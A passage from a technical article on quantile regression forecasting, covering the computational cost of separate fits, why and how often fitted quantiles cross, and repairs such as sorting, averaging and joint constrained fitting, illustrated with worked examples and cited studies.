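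Training two networks should take about twice as long as training one, and it did on the two series with matching settings. On the other four, the batch size or learning rate differed, which may explain the uneven training-time ratios. A separate test with conformal calibration on nine datasets gave ratios from 1.8 to 2.0. For kernel machines, which predict from an observation's similarity to past ones, the pinball version took more than three times as long. The number of fits cannot explain all of that increase, so the optimisation must also have differed.

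However, the pinball loss does not require two networks. In *Relaxed Quantile Regression*, Pouplin, Jeffares and colleagues (2024) write quantile regression as the sum of two pinball losses and note that a single network with two outputs usually learns both quantiles. They describe the overhead compared with a point forecast as negligible. Anand and colleagues did not time such a network, so their results measure the time added by a second training run and do not show that the Tube loss is faster than the pinball loss. A forecaster with two processors could also train two separate networks at once and wait little longer than for one, though the total computation would still double.

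For linear models, a forecaster can avoid most of the repeated work without linking the estimates. The position of a fitted quantile depends on the outcomes it passes through and on which side of it the others lie. *Fast Algorithms for the Quantile Regression Process* uses the fit at one level to guess those sides for the next. It merges the observations far above the line into one artificial observation and those far below into another, then solves the smaller problem and checks the guesses. With 50,000 observations and 20 coefficients, about 3,000 observations remain. If too many guesses were wrong, the algorithm restores observations and solves the problem again, so the estimates match those from separate fits.

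A faster approximation takes a single step from the neighbouring level:

β̂(τⱼ) = β̂(τⱼ₋₁) + H⁻¹ × (1/n) Σᵢ (τⱼ − 1{yᵢ ≤ xᵢᵀβ̂(τⱼ₋₁)}) xᵢ

H is the density-weighted matrix from the variance formula for quantile regression. With no inputs, moving from the 0.90 to the 0.91 quantile means adding about 0.01 divided by the density. These are the times for 99 levels on a simulated wage dataset of that size:

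| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Each level from scratch, simplex | 1,084 s |
| Reusing the neighbouring fit, simplex | 58 s |
| Reusing the neighbouring fit, interior point | 31 s |
| One-step approximation | 8 s |

The approximation failed to converge in 42% of simulated samples of 500 observations, but almost never in samples of 5,000 or more. In the smaller samples, it still estimated the tail quantiles more accurately than separate fits did, possibly because each step carries over some information from less extreme quantiles.

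Fitting each quantile separately takes more computation if the forecaster also wants to choose the levels. Anand and colleagues point out that finding the narrowest interval requires two fits for every candidate pair of levels. For an 80% interval with lower levels from 0.01 to 0.19 in steps of 0.01, that makes 38 fits. One network that takes the level as an extra input can learn all the quantiles in one training run, after which comparing pairs takes almost no computation.

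Pouplin and colleagues warn that learning every quantile level is harder, and that choosing the narrowest pair of quantiles can reduce coverage because the search tends to select intervals that estimation error has made too narrow. In a benchmark reported by Anand and colleagues, choosing the narrowest 90% interval instead of the equal-tailed one lowered coverage on all twelve datasets, from an average of 88.4% to 86.3%.

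### Reasons to fit quantiles separately

Separate fitting needs no special software, and the fits can run in parallel. It also makes adding a quantile easy. When CAISO moved from the 97.5th percentile to the 90th, a forecaster with separate models could have added the new level without changing any existing forecast, whereas retraining a joint model with an extra level may change all of them.

The inputs can also differ. A forecaster might include spare generating capacity in the model for high electricity prices but leave it out of the model for low ones, where it could add more noise than information.

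Separate fitting also prevents one quantile level from affecting the fit at another. Liu and Wu show that for standard normal errors, the expected pinball loss of the true τ quantile equals the normal density at that quantile, which is 0.40 at the median, 0.10 at the 0.95 level and 0.03 at the 0.99 level. If linked quantiles have equal weights, the central ones therefore contribute much more to the total loss than the tails, which the fit may neglect. Liu and Wu suggest dividing each loss by its expected size, which gives the 0.99 quantile about 15 times the weight of the median. With separate models, these weights would have no effect, because rescaling a loss does not change where its minimum lies.

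Quantiles fitted together can also interfere with one another through shared training settings. When OpenSTEF's version of XGBoost learns several quantiles together, its guide recommends limiting the step size to at most twice the smallest distance from any quantile level to 0 or 1, because training can otherwise diverge. For levels from 0.1 to 0.9, the limit is 0.2. Adding the 0.01 quantile lowers it to 0.02 for every level, including the median.

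## Why do separately fitted quantiles cross, and how often?

The quantiles of a single sample cannot cross, even when computed separately. For the shop's ten demands, every quantile is a value from the same sorted list, and a higher level never gives a smaller value. Quantiles from a regression whose only input is an indicator for busy days cannot cross either, because the fit at each level is the sample quantile of each group. Crossing becomes possible when a model uses data from some input values to make forecasts at others, as a straight line does.

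Even fitted lines stay in order at the average of the inputs. EViews' *User’s Guide*, the manual of a statistics program, credits this result to a 1982 paper by Bassett and Koenker. To see why it holds, write the pinball loss as ρτ(u) = τu + max(−u, 0). The total loss of a linear fit with coefficients β is then

Rτ(β) = τn(ȳ − x̄ᵀβ) + D(β)

where ȳ and x̄ are the averages of the outcomes and inputs, and D(β) is the total amount by which forecasts are too high. The level τ appears only in the first term. Suppose β₁ minimises the loss at level τ₁ and β₂ minimises it at a higher level τ₂. Exchanging the two fits cannot lower the combined loss, so

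Rτ₁(β₁) + Rτ₂(β₂) ≤ Rτ₁(β₂) + Rτ₂(β₁)

The terms in ȳ and D cancel, which leaves

(τ₂ − τ₁)(x̄ᵀβ₂ − x̄ᵀβ₁) ≥ 0

At x̄, the fit for the higher level is therefore at least as high as the fit for the lower one, whether or not the linear model is correct. For trees and neural networks, by the same argument, the average fitted value over the training data is at least as high for the higher level. The argument requires both levels to use the same kind of model and the same penalty, and the optimiser to find the minimum, and even then individual forecasts can cross.

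### Two lines that meet

Suppose a forecaster fits the line 2 + 0.5x for the 10% quantile and 6 + 0.3x for the 90% quantile.

| Input x | 0 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% quantile | 2 | 7 | 12 | 14.5 |
| 90% quantile | 6 | 9 | 12 | 13.5 |
| Width | 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The interval's width is 4 − 0.2x, so the two quantile lines meet at x = 20, and beyond that the lower quantile line is above the upper one. The lines must be in the right order at the average training input, so that average cannot be above 20.

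Any two quantile lines that are not parallel cross somewhere, which may be harmless if it happens far from the data. *Solution to the Non-Monotonicity and Crossing Problems in Quantile Regression* (2021) accepts a model whose lines cross only outside the convex hull of the data, which for a single input is the range from its smallest to its largest value. If the training inputs ran from 0 to 15 and the lines crossed between 15 and 25, the forecaster would see no crossing in the training data, but a forecast at x = 25 would have a lower bound above its upper bound.

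### Noise and the wrong model form

Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2010), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, distinguish two cases by what the fits would converge to with unlimited data. If those limiting curves are in order, the fitted curves can cross only because of estimation error, which shrinks with more data. If the model has the wrong form, the limiting curves may themselves cross, and more data will not help. The limiting curves of a wrong model can also be inaccurate without crossing.

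Separately fitted quantile lines can cross even with unlimited data. For example, demand at a café in a rainy town is spread evenly from 10 to 30 on dry days and from 18 to 22 on wet days, however hard it rains. The forecaster codes the weather as x = 0 for dry, 1 for light rain and 2 for heavy rain, and fits a line in x to each bound of an 80% interval. With unlimited data, the lower line is 14.8 + 3.2x and the upper line is 25.2 − 3.2x, so in heavy rain the lower bound is 21.2 and the upper bound is 18.8.

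| Weather | Share of days | True interval | Fitted interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 25% | 12 to 28 | 14.8 to 25.2 | 52% |
| Light rain | 70% | 18.4 to 21.6 | 18 to 22 | 100% |
| Heavy rain | 5% | 18.4 to 21.6 | 21.2 to 18.8 | 0% |

The spread narrows sharply between dry days and light rain, and the fitted lines extend that narrowing to heavy rain, where it does not occur. Heavy rain is too rare to correct the fit. Average coverage is still 83%. Replacing the weather code with an indicator for rain would give the true intervals. Chernozhukov and colleagues generally recommend this kind of remedy, in which a richer set of transformed inputs lets the model follow the true quantiles closely enough to keep its estimates in order.

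Quantile estimates from decision trees can cross for a similar reason if the trees for different quantile levels split the data differently. In the earlier café example, a tree for the 0.2 quantile that separates quiet days from busy ones gives 18.8 on quiet days. A tree for the 0.3 quantile that does not separate them gives 18.67 every day. Each value is correct for the group of days it describes, but on quiet days the 0.2 quantile estimate is above the 0.3 quantile estimate.

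Wherever two fitted quantiles cross, exchanging their values would reduce the combined pinball loss by (τ₂ − τ₁) times the gap between them. The crossing remains because the model cannot represent the exchanged values. Taking the higher of two crossing lines at every x gives a bent line, which a linear model cannot produce.

In some models, quantiles never cross even when the forecaster fits each one separately. *An Exact Pointwise Characterization for Total Variation Denoising in Quantile Regression* (Ghoshal and Chatterjee, 2026) proves this for a method that fits a value θᵢ to each point in a series and adds the penalty λ Σ|θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ| to discourage jumps. Exchanging the values of two fits where they cross cannot increase their combined penalty, so a crossing pair is never optimal. The result holds for any penalty with this property, called submodularity. It also requires the same λ at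 both quantile levels, so tuning λ separately for each level loses the guarantee. Second-order trend filtering, a related method, lacks this guarantee, and the paper gives an example in which its curves cross.

### When noise is enough

Even if a linear model is correct, its estimated quantiles can cross by chance. Suppose it has one input, and the errors are independent of that input. At an input z standard deviations from the average, the estimated gap between two quantiles has a variance of about

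[τ₁(1 − τ₁)/f₁² + τ₂(1 − τ₂)/f₂² − 2τ₁(1 − τ₂)/(f₁f₂)] × (1 + z²)/n

where f₁ and f₂ are the error densities at the two quantiles. The third term comes from the covariance between the two estimates. Treating the estimated gap as normally distributed gives the probability that it is negative. The table shows this for standard normal errors.

| Levels | Observations | Distance from average, z | Probability of crossing |
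|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.95 | 100 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.90 and 0.95 | 100 | 2 | 15% |
| 0.90 and 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 23% |
| 0.90 and 0.95 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.05% |
| 0.50 and 0.55 | 100 | 2 | 15% |
| 0.98 and 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 32% |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 100 | 2 | Less than one in a million |

These figures are approximate. For the 0.90 and 0.95 levels with 100 observations, the formula gives a 1% chance of crossing even at the average input, where the two fits cannot cross.

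The covariance makes crossing less likely, because the two estimates tend to move together. If the forecaster estimated the 0.90 and 0.95 quantiles from two different samples of 100, the third term would disappear and the 15% in the table would rise to more than 25%. Fitting each level to its own random subset of the data also reduces the covariance, which makes crossing more likely.

The tails are less of a special case than they may seem. If two levels are a small distance δ apart, the true gap is about δ/f and its standard error is about √(δ(1 + z²)/n)/f. The density f cancels, so the gap is roughly

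√(nδ/(1 + z²))

standard errors above zero, wherever in the distribution it lies. That is why the 0.50 and 0.55 quantiles cross as often as the 0.90 and 0.95 quantiles. Tail quantiles cross more often mainly because forecasters tend to choose closer levels there, such as 0.975 and 0.99. When tail quantiles do cross, the overlap also tends to be larger, since both the gap and its error grow as the density falls.

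Adding inputs makes crossing more likely, just as moving away from the average does. With d independent inputs, z² becomes the sum of their squared distances, which is typically about d. With 1,000 observations, 20 inputs and 19 levels from 0.05 to 0.95, each neighbouring pair has about a 6% probability of crossing, so a typical forecast contains about one crossed pair even though the model is correct.

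This kind of crossing disappears as the sample grows. *Testing Conditional Independence via Quantile Regression Based Partial Copulas* (2020) notes that, with enough observations, consistent estimates on a fixed grid of levels will be in order with high probability. *Soft-Noncrossing Bayesian Panel Quantile Regression for Measuring Climate Tail Risk* (2026) shows that the probability of crossing in a Bayesian model with p terms is at most p exp(−m²/(2p²ν²)), where m is the margin between the true quantiles and ν measures the estimation error. Larger samples reduce crossing less if the grid also becomes finer, because the spacing δ between levels shrinks.

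### Measured rates

Published crossing rates range from a fraction of a percent to 100%, partly because researchers count different things. Most count a forecast as crossed if the quantiles at any two neighbouring levels are out of order, so adding levels raises the rate.

Neighbouring quantiles cross much more often than the outermost pair, and the difference is clearest in survival forecasts. In *Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2026) report that when the levels 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 were fitted separately, at least one neighbouring pair crossed in 18.2% of cases on real data and 34.2% on simulated data. The 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, which bound an 80% interval, crossed in only 0.18% and 2.11% of cases.

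Yao and Franklin likewise consider crossing between the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles rare in practice, but they give no rate. They measured crossing on denser grids, with ten levels for the simulated air pollution and nine for the Californian data. The table gives results for separate sets of trees, and a lower CRPS is better.

| Loss | Smoothing | Simulated: crossing | California: crossing | California: CRPS |
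|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball, unsmoothed | None | 13% | 36% | 1.33 |
| Huber | 0.1 | 69% | 97% | 2.60 |
| Huber | 1.0 | 14% | 36% | 1.22 |
| Arctan | 0.1 | 19% | 29% | 1.20 |
| Arctan | 1.0 | 0% | 1% | 2.85 |
| Convolution, Gaussian kernel | 0.1 | 43% | 84% | 2.32 |
| Convolution, Gaussian kernel | 0.5 | 2% | 5% | 1.37 |
| Convolution, Gaussian kernel | 1.0 | 0% | 1% | 1.89 |

The training algorithm matters as well as the data. Yao and Franklin link high crossing rates to unstable second derivatives, which cause poor splits in the trees. Before they standardised the training outcomes, their convolution losses also crossed in 20 to 45% of cases because very large errors caused numerical overflow. Growing one set of trees for all quantile levels reduced the crossing rates of the unsmoothed loss only to 12% and 22%, and the lightly smoothed Huber loss still crossed in 75% of the Californian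 cases.

*Parallel gradient boosting for flexible estimation of conditional distributions* (Chapelle, Vayatis and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with 20 evenly spaced quantile levels on a simulated dataset with one input, whose outcomes form two separate clusters for some input values. With XGBoost, single-split trees and a learning rate of 0.02, more than half of the quantile curves crossed another. Their own method, which grows one tree for all levels at each step, had no crossings with the same settings, though they warn that it can still produce some on dense grids. The result comes from a single example, and a curve was counted if it crossed another anywhere, so it does not mean that half of all forecasts were out of order.

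Sharing parameters between quantiles does not by itself prevent crossing. The highest crossing rates come from networks whose outputs all shared the same hidden layers, but with nothing to force the quantiles into order. In *Crossing-Free Probabilistic K-Line Forecasts Without Retraining*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained one such network for each of 12 stocks to predict the next day's opening, high, low and closing prices at nine quantile levels. Quantiles crossed on an average of 87.7% of test days. The rate ranged from 44.7% to 100% across stocks, reaching 100% for six of them.

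Eight pretrained forecasting models tested on the same stocks had average crossing rates between 0 and 3.1%. The quantiles from Chronos, Moirai and Kronos cannot cross, because these models simulate future prices and take all their quantiles from a single sorted list of the simulated values, as with the shop's demands.

With four prices and nine levels, each stock forecast contains 32 neighbouring pairs. If the pairs crossed independently, a 6% chance for each would produce at least one crossing on 88% of days. The same calculation gives about 5% per pair for the unsmoothed trees on the Californian data and for the survival forecasts on real data. Crossings tend to occur together, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that much of the difference between 18%, 36% and 88% comes from how many pairs each study checked.

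Chang (2025), in *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression*, writes that when the spread of outcomes varies with the inputs, separate fits can cross for more than 80% of observations under the strict definition. Chang works with student growth percentiles, which measure progress by comparing each pupil's test score with 100 quantiles predicted from earlier scores. The 100 quantiles form 99 neighbouring pairs, so a crossing probability of under 2% per pair would be enough to reach 80%. In Chang's data, the crossings are visible mainly among pupils with high earlier scores, many of whom are close to the maximum mark.

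### What a crossed forecast breaks

Crossed quantiles imply a negative probability. At x = 25, the two lines put the 10% quantile at 14.5 and the 90% quantile at 13.5. The outcome would then have a 90% chance of being at most 13.5 but only a 10% chance of being at most 14.5, which leaves a probability of −80% for the values in between. A forecaster has to put such quantiles in order before using them to calculate the chance of exceeding a pollution limit. Yao and Franklin did this by sorting them.

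The interval is empty, since no outcome can be above 14.5 and below 13.5. Its coverage is zero, but its width of −1 lowers the average width, which makes the forecasts look sharper than they are. The usual formula for the interval score also no longer makes sense, because an outcome of 14 is both below the lower bound and above the upper bound. Adding the two pinball losses still works. Each is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and multiplying their sum by 2/α, which is 10 here, gives an interval score of 9. Yao and Franklin added a penalty for inverted intervals when they tuned their smoothing parameters.

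Decisions based on crossed quantiles can contradict each other. If the cost of a missed sale rises, the shop's best quantile level also rises, say from 0.85 to 0.9, and it should stock at least as much as before. If those two quantiles cross, it would stock less. Crossing can also make a pupil's growth percentile ambiguous. If the 60th percentile curve is at 2,510 points and the 61st is at 2,508, a pupil with 2,509 points is below the 60th percentile and above the 61st.

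Crossing also interferes with the standard errors of quantile regression, which require an estimate of the density of outcomes. One method fits two extra quantiles, slightly above and below the level of interest, and divides the difference in their levels by the difference in their fitted values. If they cross, the estimated density is negative. According to EViews, the difference in fitted values is guaranteed to be positive only at the average input, so Hendricks and Koenker changed the method to use only positive values.

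Quantiles in the right order can still be badly wrong. On dry days, the rainy café's bounds are in order but cover only 52% of outcomes. Among the stock forecasts, the network that crossed on 88% of days had an average pinball loss of 6.66, lower than every pretrained model except Kronos, at 6.55. The other seven ranged from 6.90 to 8.37. These averages are in each stock's own currency units, so a few high-priced stocks dominate them. On the Californian data, the arctan loss with light smoothing had the best CRPS in the table despite crossing in 29% of cases. Heavier smoothing nearly eliminated the crossings but more than doubled the CRPS.

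### Crossing as a warning

*Bootstrap inference for quantile-based modal regression* (2020) cites Koenker for the view that a correct model can produce some crossings in a finite sample, but a large number implies that the model is wrong. Chang also regards substantial crossing as evidence that a model does not capture how the distribution changes with the inputs. However, the probabilities above suggest that even a correct model can produce crossed quantiles in most forecasts when it has many inputs and closely spaced levels.

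The size of the crossings is more informative than their number. *Bayesian Quantile Deep Echo State Networks for Nonlinear Time Series* (2026) recommends reporting the average and largest adjustments needed to sort the quantiles, since a count of zero after sorting does not show how far out of order they were. It also gives a condition under which two linear fits cannot cross. When every input is scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the difference between the intercepts must be at least the sum of the absolute differences between the slopes. For the two lines in the example, with x from 0 to 15, the intercepts differ by 2.5 and the slopes by 1.5 after scaling, so the lines cannot cross in that range. With x from 0 to 30, the differences are 1 and 3, and the condition fails.

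Which levels cross, and where, also helps identify the cause. If the 0.90 and 0.95 quantiles cross at the edge of a sample of 100, noise is enough to explain it. If the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles of a simple linear model cross within the range of the data, noise is very unlikely to be the cause, and a missing input, a wrong functional form or a failure in training is more likely. Refitting with more data helps separate these explanations, because crossings caused by noise should become rarer, while those caused by a wrong functional form will remain.

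## Can crossing be repaired after the fit?

Sorting a finished forecast removes every crossing. For each set of inputs, the forecaster assigns the smallest fitted value to the lowest quantile level, the next smallest to the next level, and so on. In an example from Yu and colleagues, sorting turns a forecast of 95, 105 and 100 for the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles into 95, 100 and 105. Sorting leaves forecasts that are already in order unchanged, and the model needs no refitting. *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (2026), which fits a separate quantile regression at each level, treats sorting as a routine last step.

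Chernozhukov and colleagues call the operation monotone rearrangement and describe it as a simulation. Draw a level U at random between 0 and 1, and take the fitted quantile at that level as a simulated outcome. The simulated outcomes have the CDF

F̂(y | x) = ∫₀¹ 1{Q̂(u | x) ≤ y} du

where Q̂ is the fitted quantile function. This is a proper CDF even if Q̂ crosses, so its quantiles are in order, and they are the sorted values.

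### The exact gain

Suppose the fitted values are q₁ at level τ₁ and q₂ at a higher level τ₂, and they cross, so that q₁ is above q₂. With the pinball loss written as τu + max(−u, 0), their combined loss for an outcome y is

τ₁(y − q₁) + τ₂(y − q₂) + max(q₁ − y, 0) + max(q₂ − y, 0)

Swapping the two values changes only the first two terms. The last two do not contain the levels, so their sum stays the same. Subtracting the loss after the swap from the loss before it leaves

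(τ₂ − τ₁)(q₁ − q₂)

This is always positive and does not depend on the outcome. In the example, swapping the median forecast of 105 and the 0.9 forecast of 100 lowers the loss by 0.4 × 5 = 2. The loss falls from 3.3 to 1.3 if the outcome is 102, and from 25.5 to 23.5 if it is 120.

Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, extend this to any number of levels with bubble sort, an algorithm that keeps swapping neighbours until none are out of order. Each swap lowers the summed loss, so the total gain is

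Σᵢ τᵢ(sᵢ − qᵢ)

where sᵢ is the sorted value at level τᵢ. The weighted interval score falls in proportion. For the crossed 80% interval from 14.5 to 13.5 in the previous section, sorting lowers the interval score by 8, from 9 to 1 if the outcome is 14.

The proof assumes that every level has the same weight. With unequal weights, w₁ on the lower level τ₁ and w₂ on the higher level τ₂, sorting can raise the loss. *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Kim, Mahoney and colleagues, 2026) works out when. If the higher level has the larger weight, sorting can't raise the loss as long as (1 − τ₁)w₁ is at least (1 − τ₂)w₂. If the lower level has the larger weight, τ₂w₂ must be at least τ₁w₁. For the median and the 0.9 quantile, this means the median's weight must be between 0.2 and 1.8 times the 0.9 quantile's weight. With a weight of 3 on the median, 1 on the 0.9 quantile and an outcome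 of 105, sorting the example raises the loss from 4.5 to 7.5, because it moves the median away from a perfect forecast. Liu and Wu suggest dividing each loss by its expected size. When the errors are normal, sorting can't raise the loss under these weights for any pair of levels.

### Distance from the true quantiles

A lower loss against the outcomes is one kind of improvement. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove another, which concerns the true quantile function Q. If Q* is the sorted version of Q̂, then for every x and every p of at least 1,

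(∫₀¹ |Q*(u | x) − Q(u | x)|ᵖ du)^(1/p) ≤ (∫₀¹ |Q̂(u | x) − Q(u | x)|ᵖ du)^(1/p)

This compares the average absolute errors across levels when p = 1, the root mean square errors when p = 2, and the largest errors in the limit of large p. The theorem requires only that the true curve never falls as the level rises, which is true of every quantile function, so it holds even with a small sample and a wrong model. For finite p above 1, the improvement is strict if the fitted curve falls over some range of levels and the true curve is strictly increasing.

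*Improving Estimates of Monotone Functions by Rearrangement* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon, 2006) proves the inequality by swapping one pair at a time. If the true median is 101 and the true 0.9 quantile is 108, the fitted values of 105 and 100 are off by 4 and 8. Swapping them reduces the errors to 1 and 3.

Sorting does not always improve both forecasts, though. If the true median is 80 and the true 0.9 quantile is 90, sorting reduces the median forecast's error from 25 to 20 but raises the 0.9 forecast's error from 10 to 15. The sum of the squared errors falls from 725 to 625, while the sum of the absolute errors stays at 35. A grid operator that uses only the 0.9 forecast to buy reserves would have been better off without sorting.

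The theorem also doesn't establish how large the improvement will be. Chernozhukov and colleagues measured it in 5,000 simulated samples modelled on the earnings of about 11,600 American men, roughly a fifth of them Vietnam veterans. They estimated quantiles of earnings with a form of quantile regression that uses the draft lottery to isolate the effect of military service. The table gives the error after repair as a percentage of the error before it. The averaging method replaces crossed neighbouring quantiles with their mean.

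| Error across levels | Veterans: sorting | Veterans: averaging | Non-veterans: sorting | Non-veterans: averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute | 97% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Root mean square | 96% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Largest | 86% | 87% | 98% | 99% |

Sorting helped most for veterans, the smaller group, where the estimates were noisiest, and it mainly reduced the worst errors. It made almost no difference for non-veterans.

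The 2006 paper reports much larger gains, from 4% to 74%, in a simulation of growth charts for 533 boys and young men. But the simulation also sorted the estimates by age, since height increases with age, and this reduced the error more than sorting by quantile level.

### Averaging instead of swapping

Isotonic regression finds the ordered values with the smallest sum of squared changes from the fitted ones. The usual algorithm works upwards from the lowest level. Whenever a value is below the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with their mean, and it keeps merging groups until the sequence is in order. It turns 95, 105 and 100 into 95, 102.5 and 102.5. The squared changes add up to 12.5, compared with 50 for sorting.

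A third method, the cumulative maximum, raises each value to the highest value at any lower level, which gives 95, 105 and 105. These are the combined losses of the median and 0.9 forecasts for three outcomes:

| Repair | Outcome 90 | Outcome 102 | Outcome 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 3.3 | 25.5 |
| Sorting | 6.5 | 1.3 | 23.5 |
| Averaging | 7.5 | 0.3 | 24.5 |
| Cumulative maximum | 9.0 | 1.8 | 21.0 |

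Fakoor and colleagues prove that averaging, like sorting, never raises the summed pinball loss. When the outcome lies outside the crossed pair, averaging reduces the loss by exactly half as much as sorting does. In this example, averaging beats sorting only if the outcome is between 101 and 104. The cumulative maximum has no such guarantee, and with an outcome of 90 it makes the forecast worse. Fakoor and colleagues give the same warning about a variant that starts at the median and works outwards.

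Sorting comes closer than averaging to the true quantiles, in squared distance, whenever the overlap is less than twice the true gap. Both methods keep the midpoint of the crossed pair, but averaging reduces the gap to zero, while sorting makes it equal to the overlap.

Crossings caused by noise are usually smaller than that, unless the levels are very close together. In the earlier calculation with 100 observations, at an input two standard deviations from the average, fewer than 1% of the crossings between the 0.90 and 0.95 quantiles would be large enough to favour averaging. About a quarter of the crossings between the 0.98 and 0.99 quantiles would be.

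Chernozhukov and colleagues likewise prefer sorting for quantiles, because averaging creates flat stretches and true quantile functions are usually steep. They report that sorting reduced the error by up to 4% more than averaging in their estimates of CDFs, but for the quantiles in the table the difference was at most one percentage point.

The two methods differ so little that the choice between them may depend on convenience. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a pretrained model for tabular data, compares their running times on forecasts with 999 quantiles each. Graphics processors sort many forecasts in parallel, whereas averaging has to work through the quantile levels in sequence. The model sorts by default for this reason and because its quantiles rarely cross.

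### A test on stock prices

Yu and colleagues tested repair on the stock forecasts that had crossed on 88% of days. Their method changes only the saved forecasts, so it requires no retraining, and it has no settings to tune. It has two steps, one for each kind of contradiction in the forecasts. First, at each quantile level, it makes the smallest changes that put the day's high at or above the opening and closing prices and the low at or below them. If the forecast high is 99 and the forecast close is 101, for example, it moves both to 100. Then, for each of the four prices, it averages the quantiles that crossed. This averaging preserves the order between prices, so it cannot undo the first step.

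The method was compared with sorting and the cumulative maximum, each combined with its own correction of the four prices. The changes are in each stock's currency.

| Repair | Average pinball loss | Average change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.66 | | |
| Cumulative maximum | 6.57 | 1.07 | 43.29 |
| Sorting | 6.56 | 1.60 | 33.59 |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 6.56 | 0.91 | 22.94 |

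All three methods removed every crossing, and their losses did not differ significantly. The new method changed the forecasts least, as it was designed to. Yu and colleagues consider this an advantage when the forecaster trusts the original model, but acknowledge that the method makes the same minimal correction when the original forecasts are poor.

Their method lowered the pinball loss for all 12 stocks, but the average improvement was only 1.5%, and some of that improvement had nothing to do with crossed quantiles. The correction to the four prices also lowered the loss of Chronos, whose quantiles cannot cross, from 7.79 to 7.68. Calibration hardly changed. For the networks, the share of outcomes at or below each quantile differed from the stated level by an average of 6.6 percentage points before the repair and 6.4 after. For four of the stocks, the difference grew slightly.

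### What the repair leaves wrong

Sorting changes the forecasts but not the fitted coefficients, which "remain uncorrected", as Szendrei, Bhattacharjee and Schaffer (2024) point out in *Fused LASSO as Non-Crossing Quantile Regression*. They consider repair after the fit appropriate for someone who wants only the forecasts, but not for someone who wants to interpret the coefficients. For example, the earlier lines 2 + 0.5x for the 10% quantile and 6 + 0.3x for the 90% quantile cross at x = 20. Beyond that point, the sorted upper bound follows the line fitted to the 10% quantile and rises by 0.5 for each unit of x, but the regression output still gives a slope of 0.3 for the 90% quantile.

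Chang objects that sorted estimates no longer minimise the original loss. This is true in that they are no longer the best fit of the chosen form, but their summed loss is lower than that of the original fit. Chang's other objection, that the underlying model still implies impossible probabilities, is harder to answer.

Sorting can also disturb the calibration of individual levels. Suppose 50% of outcomes fall at or below the fitted median and 90% at or below the fitted 0.9 quantile, but the two sometimes cross, and on 2% of days the outcome lands between the crossed values. On those days the outcome is below the median forecast and above the 0.9 forecast. Sorting swaps the two forecasts, so the shares become 48% and 92%. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (2025) gives a sequence of outcomes on which an online method that adjusts each quantile after every outcome reaches the right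 coverage at both levels without repair, but fails at one or more of them with either sorting or averaging. A forecaster using conformalised quantile regression should therefore sort before calibrating, so that the coverage guarantee applies to the sorted forecasts.

An interval can be far too narrow even where the quantile lines haven't crossed, and sorting doesn't fix this. At x = 19, the two lines give an interval from 11.5 to 11.7, which sorting leaves unchanged. If the outcome there were normally distributed around the middle of that interval, with a true 80% interval 4 units wide, the fitted interval would cover about 5% of outcomes. At x = 25, sorting turns an empty interval into one that is 1 unit wide, which would cover about 25% under the same assumption. The sorted width is |4 − 0.2x|, so it shrinks to zero at x = 20 and then grows back to 4 at x = 40. A reader of the sorted forecasts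 would see uncertainty disappear and return only because the two fitted lines cross.

Sorting also doesn't correct a wrong functional form. In the rainy café example, the fitted lines crossed on days of heavy rain, when demand is spread evenly from 18 to 22.

| Heavy-rain days | Interval | Coverage | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted lines | 21.2 to 18.8 | 0% | 23.2 |
| Averaging | 20 to 20 | 0% | 10.0 |
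| Sorting | 18.8 to 21.2 | 60% | 4.0 |
| True quantiles | 18.4 to 21.6 | 80% | 3.6 |

Sorting comes close to the true interval here, partly because the overlap of 2.4 happens to be near the true width of 3.2. But heavy rain is rare. On the much more common dry days, the bounds are in order but too close together, so sorting leaves them unchanged.

How much sorting changes the quantile curve can help reveal a wrong model. Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest drawing a confidence band around the whole unsorted curve and checking whether the sorted curve stays inside it. If the crossings come only from noise, the two curves have the same large-sample distribution, so the usual standard errors and bootstrap methods still apply after sorting. If the model's limiting curves cross, the sorted and unsorted estimates converge to different curves, and with enough data the sorted curve will leave the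 band. In the earnings data it stayed inside, even for the large group of non-veterans, which suggests that those crossings were noise. The test is conservative, so it can miss a wrong model.

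## What is gained by fitting all the quantiles together?

Fitting the quantiles together can build their order into the model, whereas sorting only reorders a finished forecast. Joint fitting can also let the estimate at each level use information from the other levels. Either benefit can occur without the other, since ordered quantiles may be no more accurate than crossed ones, and quantiles that share parameters can still cross.

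On the data used for fitting, an order constraint can never beat sorting. For a given model, with equal weights on the levels, separate fits reach the lowest total pinball loss the model allows. The constraint rules out some of the candidate fits, so it can only raise that minimum, while sorting can only lower it:

loss of separate fits after sorting ≤ loss of separate fits ≤ loss of constrained joint fit

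Any gain in accuracy must therefore appear on new data, where a constrained model may do better because it fits less of the noise.

### Fitting in sequence

Wu and Liu (2009), in *Stepwise multiple quantile regression estimation using non-crossing constraints*, proposed keeping quantiles in order by fitting them one at a time, in both linear and kernel models. The forecaster first fits one level, typically the median, then fits the next by ordinary quantile regression with the added constraint that it must not cross the first, and continues outwards. The procedure never revises earlier fits, and Szendrei and colleagues object that the choice of starting level can be arbitrary.

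The café example shows how the starting level can matter. Its separately fitted lines for the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles cross in heavy rain. As before, light rain (x = 1) falls on 70% of days and heavy rain (x = 2) on 5%. The table shows what each method would give with unlimited data. On dry days, all the methods give the same interval, 14.8 to 25.2.

| Method | Light rain | Heavy rain | Average interval score, all days |
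|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fits | 18 to 22 | 21.2 to 18.8 | 9.44 |
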